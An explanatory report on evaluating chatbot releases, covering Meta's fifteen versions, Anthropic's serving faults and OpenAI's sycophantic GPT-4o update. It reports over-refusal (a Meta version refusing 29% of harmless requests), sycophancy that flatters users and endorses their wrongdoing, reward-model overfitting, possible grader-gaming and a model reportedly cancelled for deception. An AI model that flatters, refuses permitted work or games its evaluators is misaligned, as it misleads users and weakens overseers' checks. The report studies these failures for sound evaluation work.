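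## From human comparison to live traffic: Meta's fifteen chatbot versions

Meta is one of the few companies to have published results from rater comparisons and live tests across successive releases. The results are for its social chatbot, which lets people on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger talk to AI characters. Nie and colleagues cover fifteen versions from March 2024 to March 2025. Meta relied mainly on raters and software to evaluate the first seven, which came before the public launch on July 29, 2024, and mainly on evidence from users for the other eight.

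### Six narrow wins before launch

Before the launch, raters chatted with a character and at each turn chose between a reply from the new version and one from its predecessor. One of the two replies, picked at random, then continued the conversation. Meta also scored replies with a reward model, which is trained on human preferences, and counted how often the new version's reply scored higher.

| Version | Raters, against previous version | Reward model, against previous version | Raters, against GPT-4o |
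| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 51.3% | 53.6% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 50.4% | 56.5% | 37.4% |
| 4 | 50.2% | 57.4% | 39.6% |
| 5 | 52.0% | 57.6% | 44.1% |
| 6 | 51.3% | 56.2% | 44.5% |
| 7 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 46.2% |

Nie and colleagues don't report the number of human comparisons or a margin of error. The earlier sample-size formula gives about 3,100 comparisons to detect a true win rate of 52.5% and 490,000 to detect one of 50.2%. Meta almost certainly didn't collect that many, so the results for versions 3 and 4 don't show that either was better than the one before.

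The series as a whole is more informative. If each version had been only as good as the last, all six win rates would exceed 50% in about one series out of 64. However, if Meta dropped candidates that lost and numbered only the winners, six wins in a row would be weak evidence that the versions were improving.

The comparisons with GPT-4o offer a second check, because GPT-4o works like a fixed reference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, combining the five steps from version 2 to version 7 gives a predicted win rate of about 56% for version 7 against version 2. The two versions' results against GPT-4o imply about 58%. These estimates are close, so the small gains probably added up to a real improvement, at least by the standards of Meta's raters.

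The reward model's margins were much larger than the raters' and didn't rise and fall with them. Version 4 had the second-highest win rate with the reward model but the lowest win rate with human raters. Meta trains the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly, so a high score from that model is weak evidence of quality. Noise in the human judgements may also explain part of the gap.

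A win rate can miss regressions, as it did with version 5. Raters preferred version 5 to version 4 in 52.0% of comparisons, but it refused 29.0% of harmless requests in Meta's internal test, up from 17.0%. It also broke its characters' instructions 22.2% of the time, up from 17.9%, and its score on a coding test fell from 64.8 to 54.8. The increase in refusals matters a lot for a social chatbot, though the lower coding score matters little.

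### How Meta measured the live versions

After the launch, A/B tests replace the human win rates. Each test lasts seven days, which covers weekdays and a weekend, and each arm usually receives 10% of traffic. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, and because both arms run at the same time, a holiday or a news event affects both.

The tests had two main measures. For engagement breadth, Meta records whether each user was active in each period of the week, such as a day, and averages the results. Engagement depth is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, among users who were active at all. For each measure, the result is the percentage difference between the two arms:

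$$\text{lift} = 100 \times \left(\frac{\text{average with the candidate}}{\text{average with the current version}} - 1\right)$$

If users of the current version are active on 2.00 days out of seven and users of the candidate on 2.09, the lift in breadth is 4.5%.

Depth can mislead when a candidate attracts new people. Suppose ten users of the current version send 20 messages each. Ten similar users of the candidate also send 20 each, but the candidate attracts five more people, who send five each. The total rises from 200 messages to 225, but the average per active user falls from 20 to 15, so the lift in depth is −25%. Meta therefore needs to read the two measures together.

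The table below gives the lifts in percent with approximate 95% margins. It also gives the win rates from two reward models, one trained on conversations from Meta's internal testing and one on conversations with users.

| Version | Breadth lift | Depth lift | Internal reward model | User reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | −0.38 ± 1.33 | +3.5 ± 4.4 | 49.7% | 52.2% |
| 9 | +1.73 ± 1.03 | +1.4 ± 4.5 | 59.4% | 53.6% |
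| 10 | +2.09 ± 1.16 | +3.8 ± 3.5 | 65.8% | 63.7% |
| 11 | +4.47 ± 1.01 | +18.2 ± 2.5 | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| 12 | +0.05 ± 0.44 | −2.9 ± 2.7 | 43.7% | 70.7% |
| 13 | +2.12 ± 0.56 | +19.4 ± 2.3 | 57.3% | 58.8% |
| 14 | +8.8 ± 2.4 | +11.2 ± 3.9 | 57.3% | 68.1% |
| 15 | +0.41 ± 0.53 | +5.0 ± 1.0 | 50.3% | 55.7% |

Nie and colleagues state that seven of the eight versions gained on both measures. Their own figures are a little less favourable, because breadth fell for version 8, though by less than the margin of error. Four versions (10, 11, 13 and 14) clearly gained on both. This is still a very good record, partly because Meta also ran live tests on promising changes to its training methods, so some of the changes in a new version had already done well with users.

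Some of the gain came from images rather than better conversation. Version 9 introduced image generation on request, which Meta credits with a 1.7% lift in breadth, roughly that version's entire gain. Version 10 began sending images unprompted, which Meta calls the main reason for that version's improvement. These tests show that the releases raised engagement, but they can't show how much the text replies improved.

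The weekly lifts compound to about 21% for breadth and 74% for depth over the eight releases. These totals probably overstate the lasting change, since people may use a new version more in its first week than later. Meta could check by leaving a small random group of users on an old version for several months.

### Why version 12 failed

Version 12 left breadth unchanged and reduced depth by 2.9%, a small but statistically significant loss. Yet its win rate was 70.7% according to the reward model trained on user conversations, the highest of any version. Its win rate was only 43.7% according to the internal reward model.

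Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting. Reinforcement learning had pushed the chatbot towards unusual replies that the user reward model scored highly with little basis. Meta now aims to keep the reward-model win rate below 65%, ideally around 60%, and treats a very high rate as a warning.

The ceiling is a rough guide at best. Version 11 scored 66.5% and was one of the most successful releases. Version 14 scored 68.1% after Meta adopted the ceiling, and had the largest lift in breadth. The gap between the two reward models separates version 12 from the others more clearly, at 27 points compared with at most 11 for any other version. But many rules would fit a single failure, and only further failures could show which one works.

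Reward models also go out of date quickly. One that Meta had trained on data up to late September 2024 matched annotators' choices in 60.8% of live chats from its latest batch. On the next three batches, the match rate was 50.3%, 50.0% and 51.3%, no better than chance. Adding new human judgements to the training data restored its accuracy each time. Without them, the model would have been of little use for checking the next release.

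A reward model's measured accuracy depends on which human judgements it is tested against. In a separate experiment, three annotators judged each pair of replies, and Meta trained reward models on the results. Against a single randomly chosen annotator per pair, one type of reward model barely improved, from 59.0% accuracy before training to between 58.9% and 60.2% after. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, its accuracy rose from 66.8% to about 71%. A second type improved by one to two points on the single judgements and by five or more on the unanimous ones.

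Noise explains much of this. If a single annotator gives the majority's answer 70% of the time, a four-point improvement in accuracy shows up as only 4 × (0.7 − 0.3), or 1.6 points. Unanimous pairs are also easier and leave out the cases where tastes differ, so they are better for checking a reward model than for estimating what all users want.

Meta reports no side-by-side human comparison for any version after the seventh, so readers can't tell from the published figures whether raters would have caught the problem with version 12.

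### What live tests add and what they cost

Users return over several days of a live test, so they run into problems that a short session with a rater can miss. In live traffic, Meta found that the chatbot sometimes repeated itself until it hit the length limit and often answered Hindi speakers in English. On a hard set of test cases, new training data reduced the share of replies in the wrong language from 75% to 1.5%. A rater panel with enough Hindi speakers could also have found the language problem, but only if Meta had known to test for it.

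Live tests and raters can also agree. In *SkillChain*, a 2026 paper on an image-based shopping assistant, raters who compared two versions side by side favoured the newer one. In a one-week A/B test of the same update, with about 80,000 daily users in the test group, the share of users who read answers to the end was 5.0 percentage points higher with the newer version, and the share who returned within seven days was 1.6 points higher.

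Offline tests don't always predict live results so well. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, studied 27 live experiments on a conversational assistant at Meta. They checked five automated evaluators, all already used by Meta's teams, on the same 157 comparisons. Only 44% of the best evaluator's firm predictions matched the live outcome, and none of the worst evaluator's did. The best evaluator found about half of the clear live effects.

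The researchers then combined several signals, including a classifier that predicts whether a user will return within six hours. They fixed the method before the next eight experiments, and it never predicted a clear gain where the live test showed a clear loss, or the reverse. It did less well on the 78 comparisons between models of the same capability tier, which are most like routine updates, finding 25 of the 33 clear effects and making 17 predictions that the live test didn't confirm. Li and colleagues use the method to choose which candidates get a live test, and base the launch decision on that test and human review.

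Live tests are scarce because each one takes up traffic for a week. If every arm needs 10% of users and no user can be in two tests of the model at once, at most ten arms can run at a time, including those that keep the current version. Even after seven days, 45 of those 78 comparisons showed no clear effect on engagement.

The larger drawback of a live test is that it exposes users to an unproven candidate. If a chatbot has ten million users, a week-long test on 10% of them exposes a million people. That may be acceptable when the risk is slightly duller conversation, as with version 12, but not when it is dangerous medical advice. Meta requires each version to pass automated safety evaluation and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) before deployment.

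### Releasing in stages and going back

An A/B test measures whether a candidate is better, while a staged release mainly limits how many people a bad candidate can affect. Engineers call the first small stage a canary. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, suggests giving a new version 5 to 10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours and being ready to roll it back.

A day or two is long enough to find severe faults. Suppose 100,000 people use the candidate and 20 of them would normally complain each day. That number typically varies by four or five by chance, so 40 complaints would stand out on the first day, but 22 would not. A short canary would also not reveal behavior that annoys people only after two weeks.

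*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds that the company must write down a stop condition before the canary begins and give someone the authority to stop it. It also requires the candidate to stay unchanged throughout the canary, because otherwise the company would no longer be observing the version that passed the offline tests.

What users ask a model can change during the test, a complication that ordinary software releases mostly avoid. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that researchers have done little formal study of canaries under such conditions. Comparing the canary group with users of the current version over the same hours is safer than comparing it with last week's figures.

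Rollback restores the old version but doesn't undo what the new one did. If an agent has sent emails or deleted files, the company needs a separate way to repair the damage. Switching versions can also upset people who are attached to a chatbot. *CoMPASS* (2026) cites a study that recorded grief in an online community for people with AI partners when the model version changed. A quick release followed by a rollback puts those users through two changes.

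### Whether engagement is the right goal

Meta chose its versions by how much people used them, but more use isn't always good for the user. Li and colleagues, who also work at Meta, write that "Engagement is not user welfare." Someone may return within six hours because the answer was useful, because it was wrong, or because the chatbot has become hard to stop using.

The best long-term evidence on companion chatbots somewhat supports this worry. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service similar to Meta's, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept using the chatbots intensively tended to report lower well-being, largely because they spent less time with other people in person. The effects were small, and the indirect link between early use and later well-being was only 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations.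 The study was observational and measured time with other people in the same survey as later chatbot use, so loneliness may have led to more chatting instead of the reverse.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, 2025) reports a randomised study of 981 people who used a chatbot for four weeks, by text or by one of two kinds of voice. Voice at first seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. The study randomised the type of chatbot but not the amount of use, so it can't prove that heavy use caused the advantage to shrink. Other research that *CoMPASS* reviews found that chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as contact with a person.

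Engagement still has some value as a measure. People who choose to come back to an entertainment product probably get something from it, and their behaviour is harder to fake than a survey answer. Meta's chatbot also got better at following instructions, as the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. But a seven-day test can't detect harm that takes a year to develop. A company concerned about such harm could survey a random sample of users from both arms of the test about loneliness and time with friends, follow them for months, and treat an unusually large rise in use as a reason to investigate before launch.

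### Changes that bypass the gate

A release gate that applies only to new models doesn't cover changes to the system prompt, the settings or the software that runs the model, any of which can also make answers worse.

Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of such failures in its Claude models. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) covers faults in the software and hardware that serve the models, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) covers changes to Claude Code, the company's programming tool.

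| Date shipped | What changed | Effect | First fix or reversal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 5, 2025 | Routing of requests | Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | September 4 |
| August 25, 2025 | Server configuration | Stray Thai or Chinese characters and errors in code | September 2 |
| August 26, 2025 | Code that selects the next word | The most likely choice sometimes disappeared | September 4 |
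| March 4, 2026 | Default reasoning effort, from high to medium | Faster but weaker answers | April 7 |
| March 26, 2026 | Clearing of old reasoning | The model forgot why it had taken earlier steps | April 10 |
| April 16, 2026 | A length limit in the system prompt | Worse coding | April 20 |

The routing fault was at first small enough to escape notice, affecting 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. On August 29 a routine change to how servers shared the load sent many more requests to the wrong place, and the fault affected 16% of requests in the worst hour two days later. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. Some had many, because the system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server.

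Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and canaries, but none of them detected these faults. Anthropic says its evaluations were noisy and that Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so the faults often didn't show in the final score. It adds that privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. User complaints were the first sign, but the three faults looked like random variation because they caused different symptoms on different systems.

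The word-selection fault came from a deeper fault in the compiler, the program that translates the engineers' code for the chips. Engineers had added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024, and they exposed the compiler fault when they rewrote the code in August and removed the workaround. The compiler fault appeared only with certain models and certain numbers of requests processed together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

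The system prompt change of 2026 is closer to an ordinary product decision. The new instruction told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool uses, and no more than 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested it internally for several weeks and found no regressions. After complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to the Claude Code system prompt, and wants more of its staff to use the same build as the public.

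Small tests by others suggest such side effects are common. Commey added general rules to the prompts of two small open models. In the worst case, answers that used and cited their sources properly fell from 26 out of 30 to 9. But prompts with stricter rules about output format made both models better at extracting data.

The same model can answer the same prompt differently under different configurations. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, ran one model on 500 questions under nine configurations. Processing a question alone instead of in a batch of 50 changed the model's top choice for the next word fragment on 1% of questions. At lower numerical precision, switching between two standard ways of doing the same calculation changed it on 8%. Most changes occurred where two options were nearly tied, which could include whether to refuse a request. Wu and Xu therefore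 recommend separate limits for each group of inputs, with a planned response to each breach, from a log entry to a full return to the old configuration.

Rater comparisons could help detect some of these faults if the company used replies from the live system. Suppose raters compare live replies with replies from a reference copy that engineers know works, and every faulty reply loses while the rest win half the time. If 16% of replies are faulty, the live system's win rate falls to 42%, and about 300 comparisons would probably be enough to detect the problem. If 0.8% are faulty, the win rate falls only to 49.6%, and detecting the problem would take more than 120,000 comparisons. Faults that affect so few replies need automated checks for specific symptoms, such as the test for unexpected characters that Anthropic added to its deployment process.

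## What human preference misses: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

The faults in Anthropic's systems made answers worse, and users complained. The problem with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025 was harder to catch, because the users who tried the update before its full release liked it. OpenAI withdrew it within days for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users even when doing so makes its answers less accurate or harms the users' interests.

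### How the update passed

In its account of the failure, OpenAI describes several kinds of review that a candidate went through at the time, but it calls only the safety evaluations "blocking".

| Review | What it covered | Power to stop a launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | None stated |
| Expert testing | Whether the model felt helpful and respectful in use | None stated |
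| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Yes |
| Tests for invented facts and deception | How often the model misleads users | Little, since OpenAI mostly used them to track progress |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | None stated, but its result decided this launch |

A model could pass all of these tests and still tell a user with no malicious intent that a bad idea is brilliant. No launch test measured sycophancy, although avoiding it was one of OpenAI's published rules for its models.

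Drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that engineers made many candidate versions, kept the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores, and gave those to some users in A/B tests. Users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. If users like flattery, choosing their favourite from a handful of candidates makes the problem worse, because the most flattering one has an advantage.

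Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the two accounts differ on how specific their concerns were. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and too validating of users. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If so, OpenAI had a specific suspicion it could have tested before the launch.

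OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against good offline results and a positive A/B test, and released the update. It later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users the next day. Complaints started immediately. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began returning users to an earlier version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems.

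That earlier version, called GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries explain that OpenAI kept GG because returning to an older version would have lost recent gains in mathematics, science and coding. The review process had therefore missed the problem at least twice, and the second time the version in use was a poor basis for comparison because it was already sycophantic. A fixed limit on sycophancy, or a comparison with a version from before March, would have been more informative.

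Nobody has published a good estimate of the harm HH did. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. But HH was live for only about four days, so most of these cases probably involved other versions.

### What went wrong in training

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably contributed most directly. A thumbs-down often indicates a real fault, but users also give a thumbs-up to replies that agree with them.

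OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 29), explains that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward signal because it relied partly on the same thumbs ratings. Training had pushed the model towards replies that users rate highly, and users in the test did rate them highly. Meta's version 12 had a similar problem with a reward model, but users' behaviour in the live test exposed it, whereas OpenAI's live test also wrongly favoured the update.

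A simple extension of the Bradley-Terry model shows how flattery can reverse a result. Let Δ*q* be the candidate's advantage in usefulness and Δ*f* its advantage from flattery, both measured on the model's score scale. Then

$$P(\text{candidate preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\Delta q + \Delta f)}}$$

| Candidate | Δ*q* | Δ*f* | Win rate | Win rate on usefulness alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
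| Less useful, more flattering | −0.10 | +0.30 | 55.0% | 47.5% |
| More useful, less flattering | +0.10 | −0.30 | 45.0% | 52.5% |

More raters wouldn't help here, since 100,000 comparisons would only make the company more certain of the 55%. The second row matters as much as the first because a gate based on preference can also block the update that would fix the problem.

### What OpenAI promised and what followed

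OpenAI's main promise was that behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality faults, could block a launch. It committed to acting on indirect measurements or qualitative warnings even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some candidates in an "alpha" phase, and publish the known limitations of even small updates.

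Three months later, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, pointed out that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had arranged no independent check. It also raises the question of who authorised the April release, which OpenAI's account leaves out.

The first substantial evidence came in August with OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On conversations resembling real traffic, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, GPT-5's responses were sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o's for free users and 75% less often for paying users.

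These improvements are large, but OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so GPT-5 may partly have learned to score well with the grader. Sycophancy also fell on live traffic, so the model is unlikely to have merely adapted to a fixed set of test messages. But if OpenAI used a similar grader for the live measurement, both results would miss the same subtle kinds of flattery. The system card also does not include a score that would have stopped the launch.

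OpenAI seems to have kept measuring sycophancy for smaller updates. After some users found GPT-5 cold, the company made it warmer and reported "no rise in sycophancy" compared with the previous personality, according to the announcement quoted by a user on OpenAI's forum in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* then compared the default model of August 15 with its October 3 replacement, using new test sets that included one on emotional reliance.

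The reported cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest sign that behaviour can now block a launch. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, attributes it to deception, one of the faults on OpenAI's 2025 list. The cancellation is weaker evidence for the promise about qualitative warnings, because a company can find deception with formal tests.

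The commercial pressure also continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### How much people like flattery

Researchers knew about the problem well before the update. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic compared correct replies with persuasive ones that endorsed a mistake, using 266 misconceptions such as the belief that only volcanic activity forms mountains. According to Georgetown Law's summary, the persuasive wrong replies beat the correct ones often enough to matter.

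That study was about facts, but much flattery is about people's conduct, where there may be no agreed answer to check against. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

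They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight turns with a chatbot set up either to endorse their actions or to disapprove of them. People who got the endorsing version rated its replies 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale, an increase of about 9%, and were 13% more willing to use it again. They also felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

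In the other two experiments, participants read about a dispute, imagined that they were the person at fault, and saw a single reply, either endorsing or critical. Participants again rated the endorsing reply higher in quality, by up to about 15%. In messages to the other person, they apologised or admitted fault 50% of the time after an endorsing reply and 75% of the time after a critical one.

These experiments strongly suggest that people can prefer a reply that makes them behave worse, but the effect sizes can't be applied directly to a release gate. Each participant saw only one kind of reply, rather than comparing the two side by side. The experiments also tested only endorsement against disapproval, and successive versions of a chatbot usually differ much less than that.

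*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) comes closer to comparing a current version with a candidate. The study compared GPT-5.4-mini's ordinary behaviour with its behaviour under three sets of standing instructions. One set told the model to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, and the other two told it to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. Naveed and Fain tested all four versions on benchmarks, then had 200 people each discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of them.

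| Version | Accuracy on general knowledge | Accuracy on TruthfulQA after pushback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy first | 53.0% | 81.9% |
| Ordinary | 54.3% | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% |

For the last column, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers to questions about common false beliefs. The general knowledge scores are nearly identical because nobody in that test expressed an opinion for the model to agree with. A test of mathematics or coding can't detect sycophancy either unless the prompt includes such an opinion, which probably helps explain why OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good in April 2025.

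Participants liked the accuracy-first version least. Its average satisfaction rating was 3.76 out of 5, against 4.41 for the ordinary model, and its trust rating was 3.73, against 4.26. But the sycophantic versions were rated no higher than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users often. This suggests that making a typical chatbot more sycophantic would do little to raise its ratings, while making it less sycophantic could lower them considerably.

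The study doesn't show whether participants disliked the disagreement itself or the way the model expressed it, because Naveed and Fain didn't vary warmth separately. They also measured accuracy on different tasks from the ones participants did. If tone was the problem, engineers could perhaps train an accurate model that people also like.

Approval may fall when flattery becomes excessive. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) collected 1,003 valid questionnaires from people who read about conflicts and rated replies ranging from critical to effusive. Trust and perceived competence rose with the amount of validation up to a point, then fell. A preference gate might therefore stop an excessively flattering candidate but favour a moderately flattering one, which users would also be slower to notice.

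The results are fairly consistent with each other if approval rises steeply as a chatbot moves from criticism to support, levels off around the way ordinary chatbots behave, and drops when the praise becomes gushing. HH is harder to place on that curve, since it won an A/B test and then drew loud complaints. The people who complained may have been a minority whose dislike barely affected the average.

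Length and confidence can mislead raters much as flattery does, because a long answer looks thorough and a firm one looks well informed. Raters notice length and tone immediately, while checking a fact may take several minutes, so a rater in a hurry will often rely on appearances. Unlike flattery, extra length is sometimes what the user needs, and a firm tone is right when the answer is certain. The company has to find out how much of a candidate's lead comes from length and tone before it decides whether the lead is deserved.

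### Which remedies would have helped

The obvious first remedy is to ask separate questions about accuracy and harm, but "Which reply do you trust more?" doesn't work as a question about accuracy. Naveed and Fain's participants trusted the accuracy-first version less than the ordinary one, and people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the sycophantic chatbot as objective, fair or honest.

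Questions about something raters can point to should work better. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in a dispute or consider their point of view, so a form could ask whether each reply does these things. It could also ask whether a reply merely tells the user what they want to hear. Yu and Rau used a six-item questionnaire of this kind, and readers' scores rose across the five levels as intended. People can apparently recognise flattery when asked about it, even if it still improves their overall opinion.

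The raters in that study judged replies to someone else's problem, which may have made the flattery easier to see. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) offers a reason for this. When one person flatters another in company, bystanders can object or laugh, but a chatbot usually flatters its user in private. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which also relied on outside raters, cautions that people in the conversation may see the same reply as reasonable agreement. The complaints about HH spread after users shared its replies in public, where others could judge them.

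Outside raters are therefore useful, but asking them to imagine themselves as the user can undo the benefit. Participants in two of Cheng and colleagues' experiments had no personal stake in the dispute, yet after imagining themselves as the person at fault, they preferred the reply that endorsed that person's actions. Google gave its image raters a similar instruction, to imagine that they were using the tool. For advice about a quarrel, it may be better to ask raters which reply they would want a friend to receive, or to show them the other side of the story first.

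The choice of inputs can also help reveal sycophancy. One of Naveed and Fain's tests gave the model each side of the same conflict in separate conversations. The strongly sycophantic version cleared both people of blame in 62.7% of 1,591 pairs, compared with 24.6% for the ordinary model and 19.4% for the accuracy-first one. Both people may occasionally deserve to be cleared, but a sharp rise in this rate from the current version to the candidate would be a warning that doesn't depend on whether raters like the replies.

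A simple way to adjust for length is to give equal weight to the prompts on which the candidate's reply is longer and those on which it is shorter. Suppose the candidate's reply is longer than the current version's on 800 of 1,000 prompts and wins 57% of those comparisons, but wins only 43% of the 200 in which its reply is shorter. Its raw win rate is 54.2%, and its adjusted win rate is 50%. But the adjustment would also remove a real improvement if the longer replies contain steps that users need, so the company should look at both figures.

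Adjusting for style won't remove sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues wrote their endorsing and critical replies in both a warm, human-like style and a neutral, machine-like one. Style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. The harm came from the endorsement, which can be brief and neutral in tone.

A company can measure its raters' biases by editing replies from the current version and having raters compare each edited reply with the original. The edits could add a sentence of praise, pad the reply without adding information, or delete words such as "probably". About 800 comparisons per type of edit would usually be enough to detect a true win rate of 55%. If replies win 55% of comparisons just because praise was added, a candidate that praises users more and wins 54% needs a much closer look before the company treats that result as an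 improvement.

In its first statement, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, which suggests longer trials as the remedy. Some effects can only appear outside the conversation. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot, then estimated how much effort it would take to make a person they knew understand it. An ordinary rating of the chatbot's reply would not measure a change in that estimate.

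But a longer A/B test with the same measures might not have stopped the release of HH. Users began complaining about the flattery on the day the release finished, so it did not take months of use to notice. OpenAI concluded that its A/B tests lacked the right signals. A short survey asking test users whether the chatbot had become too agreeable would probably have been more useful than another month of thumbs ratings.

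### How much weight an expert's impression deserves

The last remedy is to let expert testers stop a launch, because in April 2025 they noticed something that the offline tests and A/B test had missed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team that objected had helped over the years to turn ChatGPT from a cautious robot into a warm companion, so it had no obvious preference for a colder model. When such a team finds a model too warm, its objection deserves more attention than a general complaint about style.

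Still, one correct warning doesn't show that testers are usually right. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. Testers may also have tastes that users don't share, and a vague objection is hard to check and hard for engineers to fix. If a veto needs no reasons, people can also use it to win internal arguments.

Even good testers would raise many false alarms if serious faults were rare. Suppose that five of every 100 updates have a serious hidden fault, and that testers object to four of those five and to 19 of the 95 sound updates. Only four of their 23 objections, or about 17%, would be correct, so an absolute veto would block 19 sound updates along with the four faulty ones.

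A temporary hold keeps most of the benefit while blocking far fewer sound updates. When a tester objects, the company delays the launch for, say, two days, writes down what the tester noticed and builds a test for it. If such tests detect 90% of the real faults and wrongly confirm 10% of the false alarms, the company would stop three or four of the four bad updates and only about two of the 19 sound ones. With five major updates a year, as GPT-4o had, it would expect about one hold a year.

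Two days would probably have been enough to test HH for sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and the method is simple. Engineers could have asked HH and GG for feedback on the same poems and arguments, with and without a remark that the user liked the work. In a similar test by Naveed and Fain, such a remark made the ordinary model's feedback more positive in 94.7% of the comparisons with a clear difference, against 65.2% for the accuracy-first version. But because GG was sycophantic too, OpenAI would have needed an absolute limit on sycophancy or an older version for comparison.

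When engineers can't find a way to test an objection in time, the decision should depend on what could go wrong. If testers find the model's jokes tiresome, the company can release the update to a small group and watch the results. If several testers independently say that the model encourages distressed people to act rashly, the company should keep the current version, even if no measurement supports the decision. OpenAI's promise to block launches on qualitative signals is most valuable in such cases.

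Testers should record their impressions before anyone shows them the A/B results. Hill and Valentino-DeVries' account suggests that the objections to HH came after users had already preferred it, when agreeing with the testers meant giving up the version users liked better. OpenAI has since said that hands-on testing should count for more before any user gets a model. If each tester also submits the prompts that caused concern and a guess at how serious the problem is, the company can compare these records with what happens after release. After a few years it would know whose warnings tend to be right and could give them more weight.

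## Why a preferred version can still be less safe, and what blocks it

The flattery in the GPT-4o update was visible in ordinary conversations. Other faults appear in only one reply out of thousands, only when someone tries to provoke them, or in actions the user doesn't see, such as an agent deleting a file. Raters who compare replies to everyday prompts will rarely encounter these faults, and when they do, they may prefer the faulty reply. A release gate therefore also needs direct tests for harm that can block a launch regardless of the win rate.

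### What an update can break

Training a model to improve one quality can damage another, and an average score may barely reflect the damage. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.4, the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), gives results on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations. GPT-5.4 scored 62.6% and GPT-5.2 scored 63.3%, which is nearly the same, but GPT-5.4's answers were 24% longer and it asked users for missing information much less often. Raters may well prefer a full answer over a request for more information, and usually they would be right, but someone who asks about a painkiller without mentioning their kidney disease needs to be asked about their health first.

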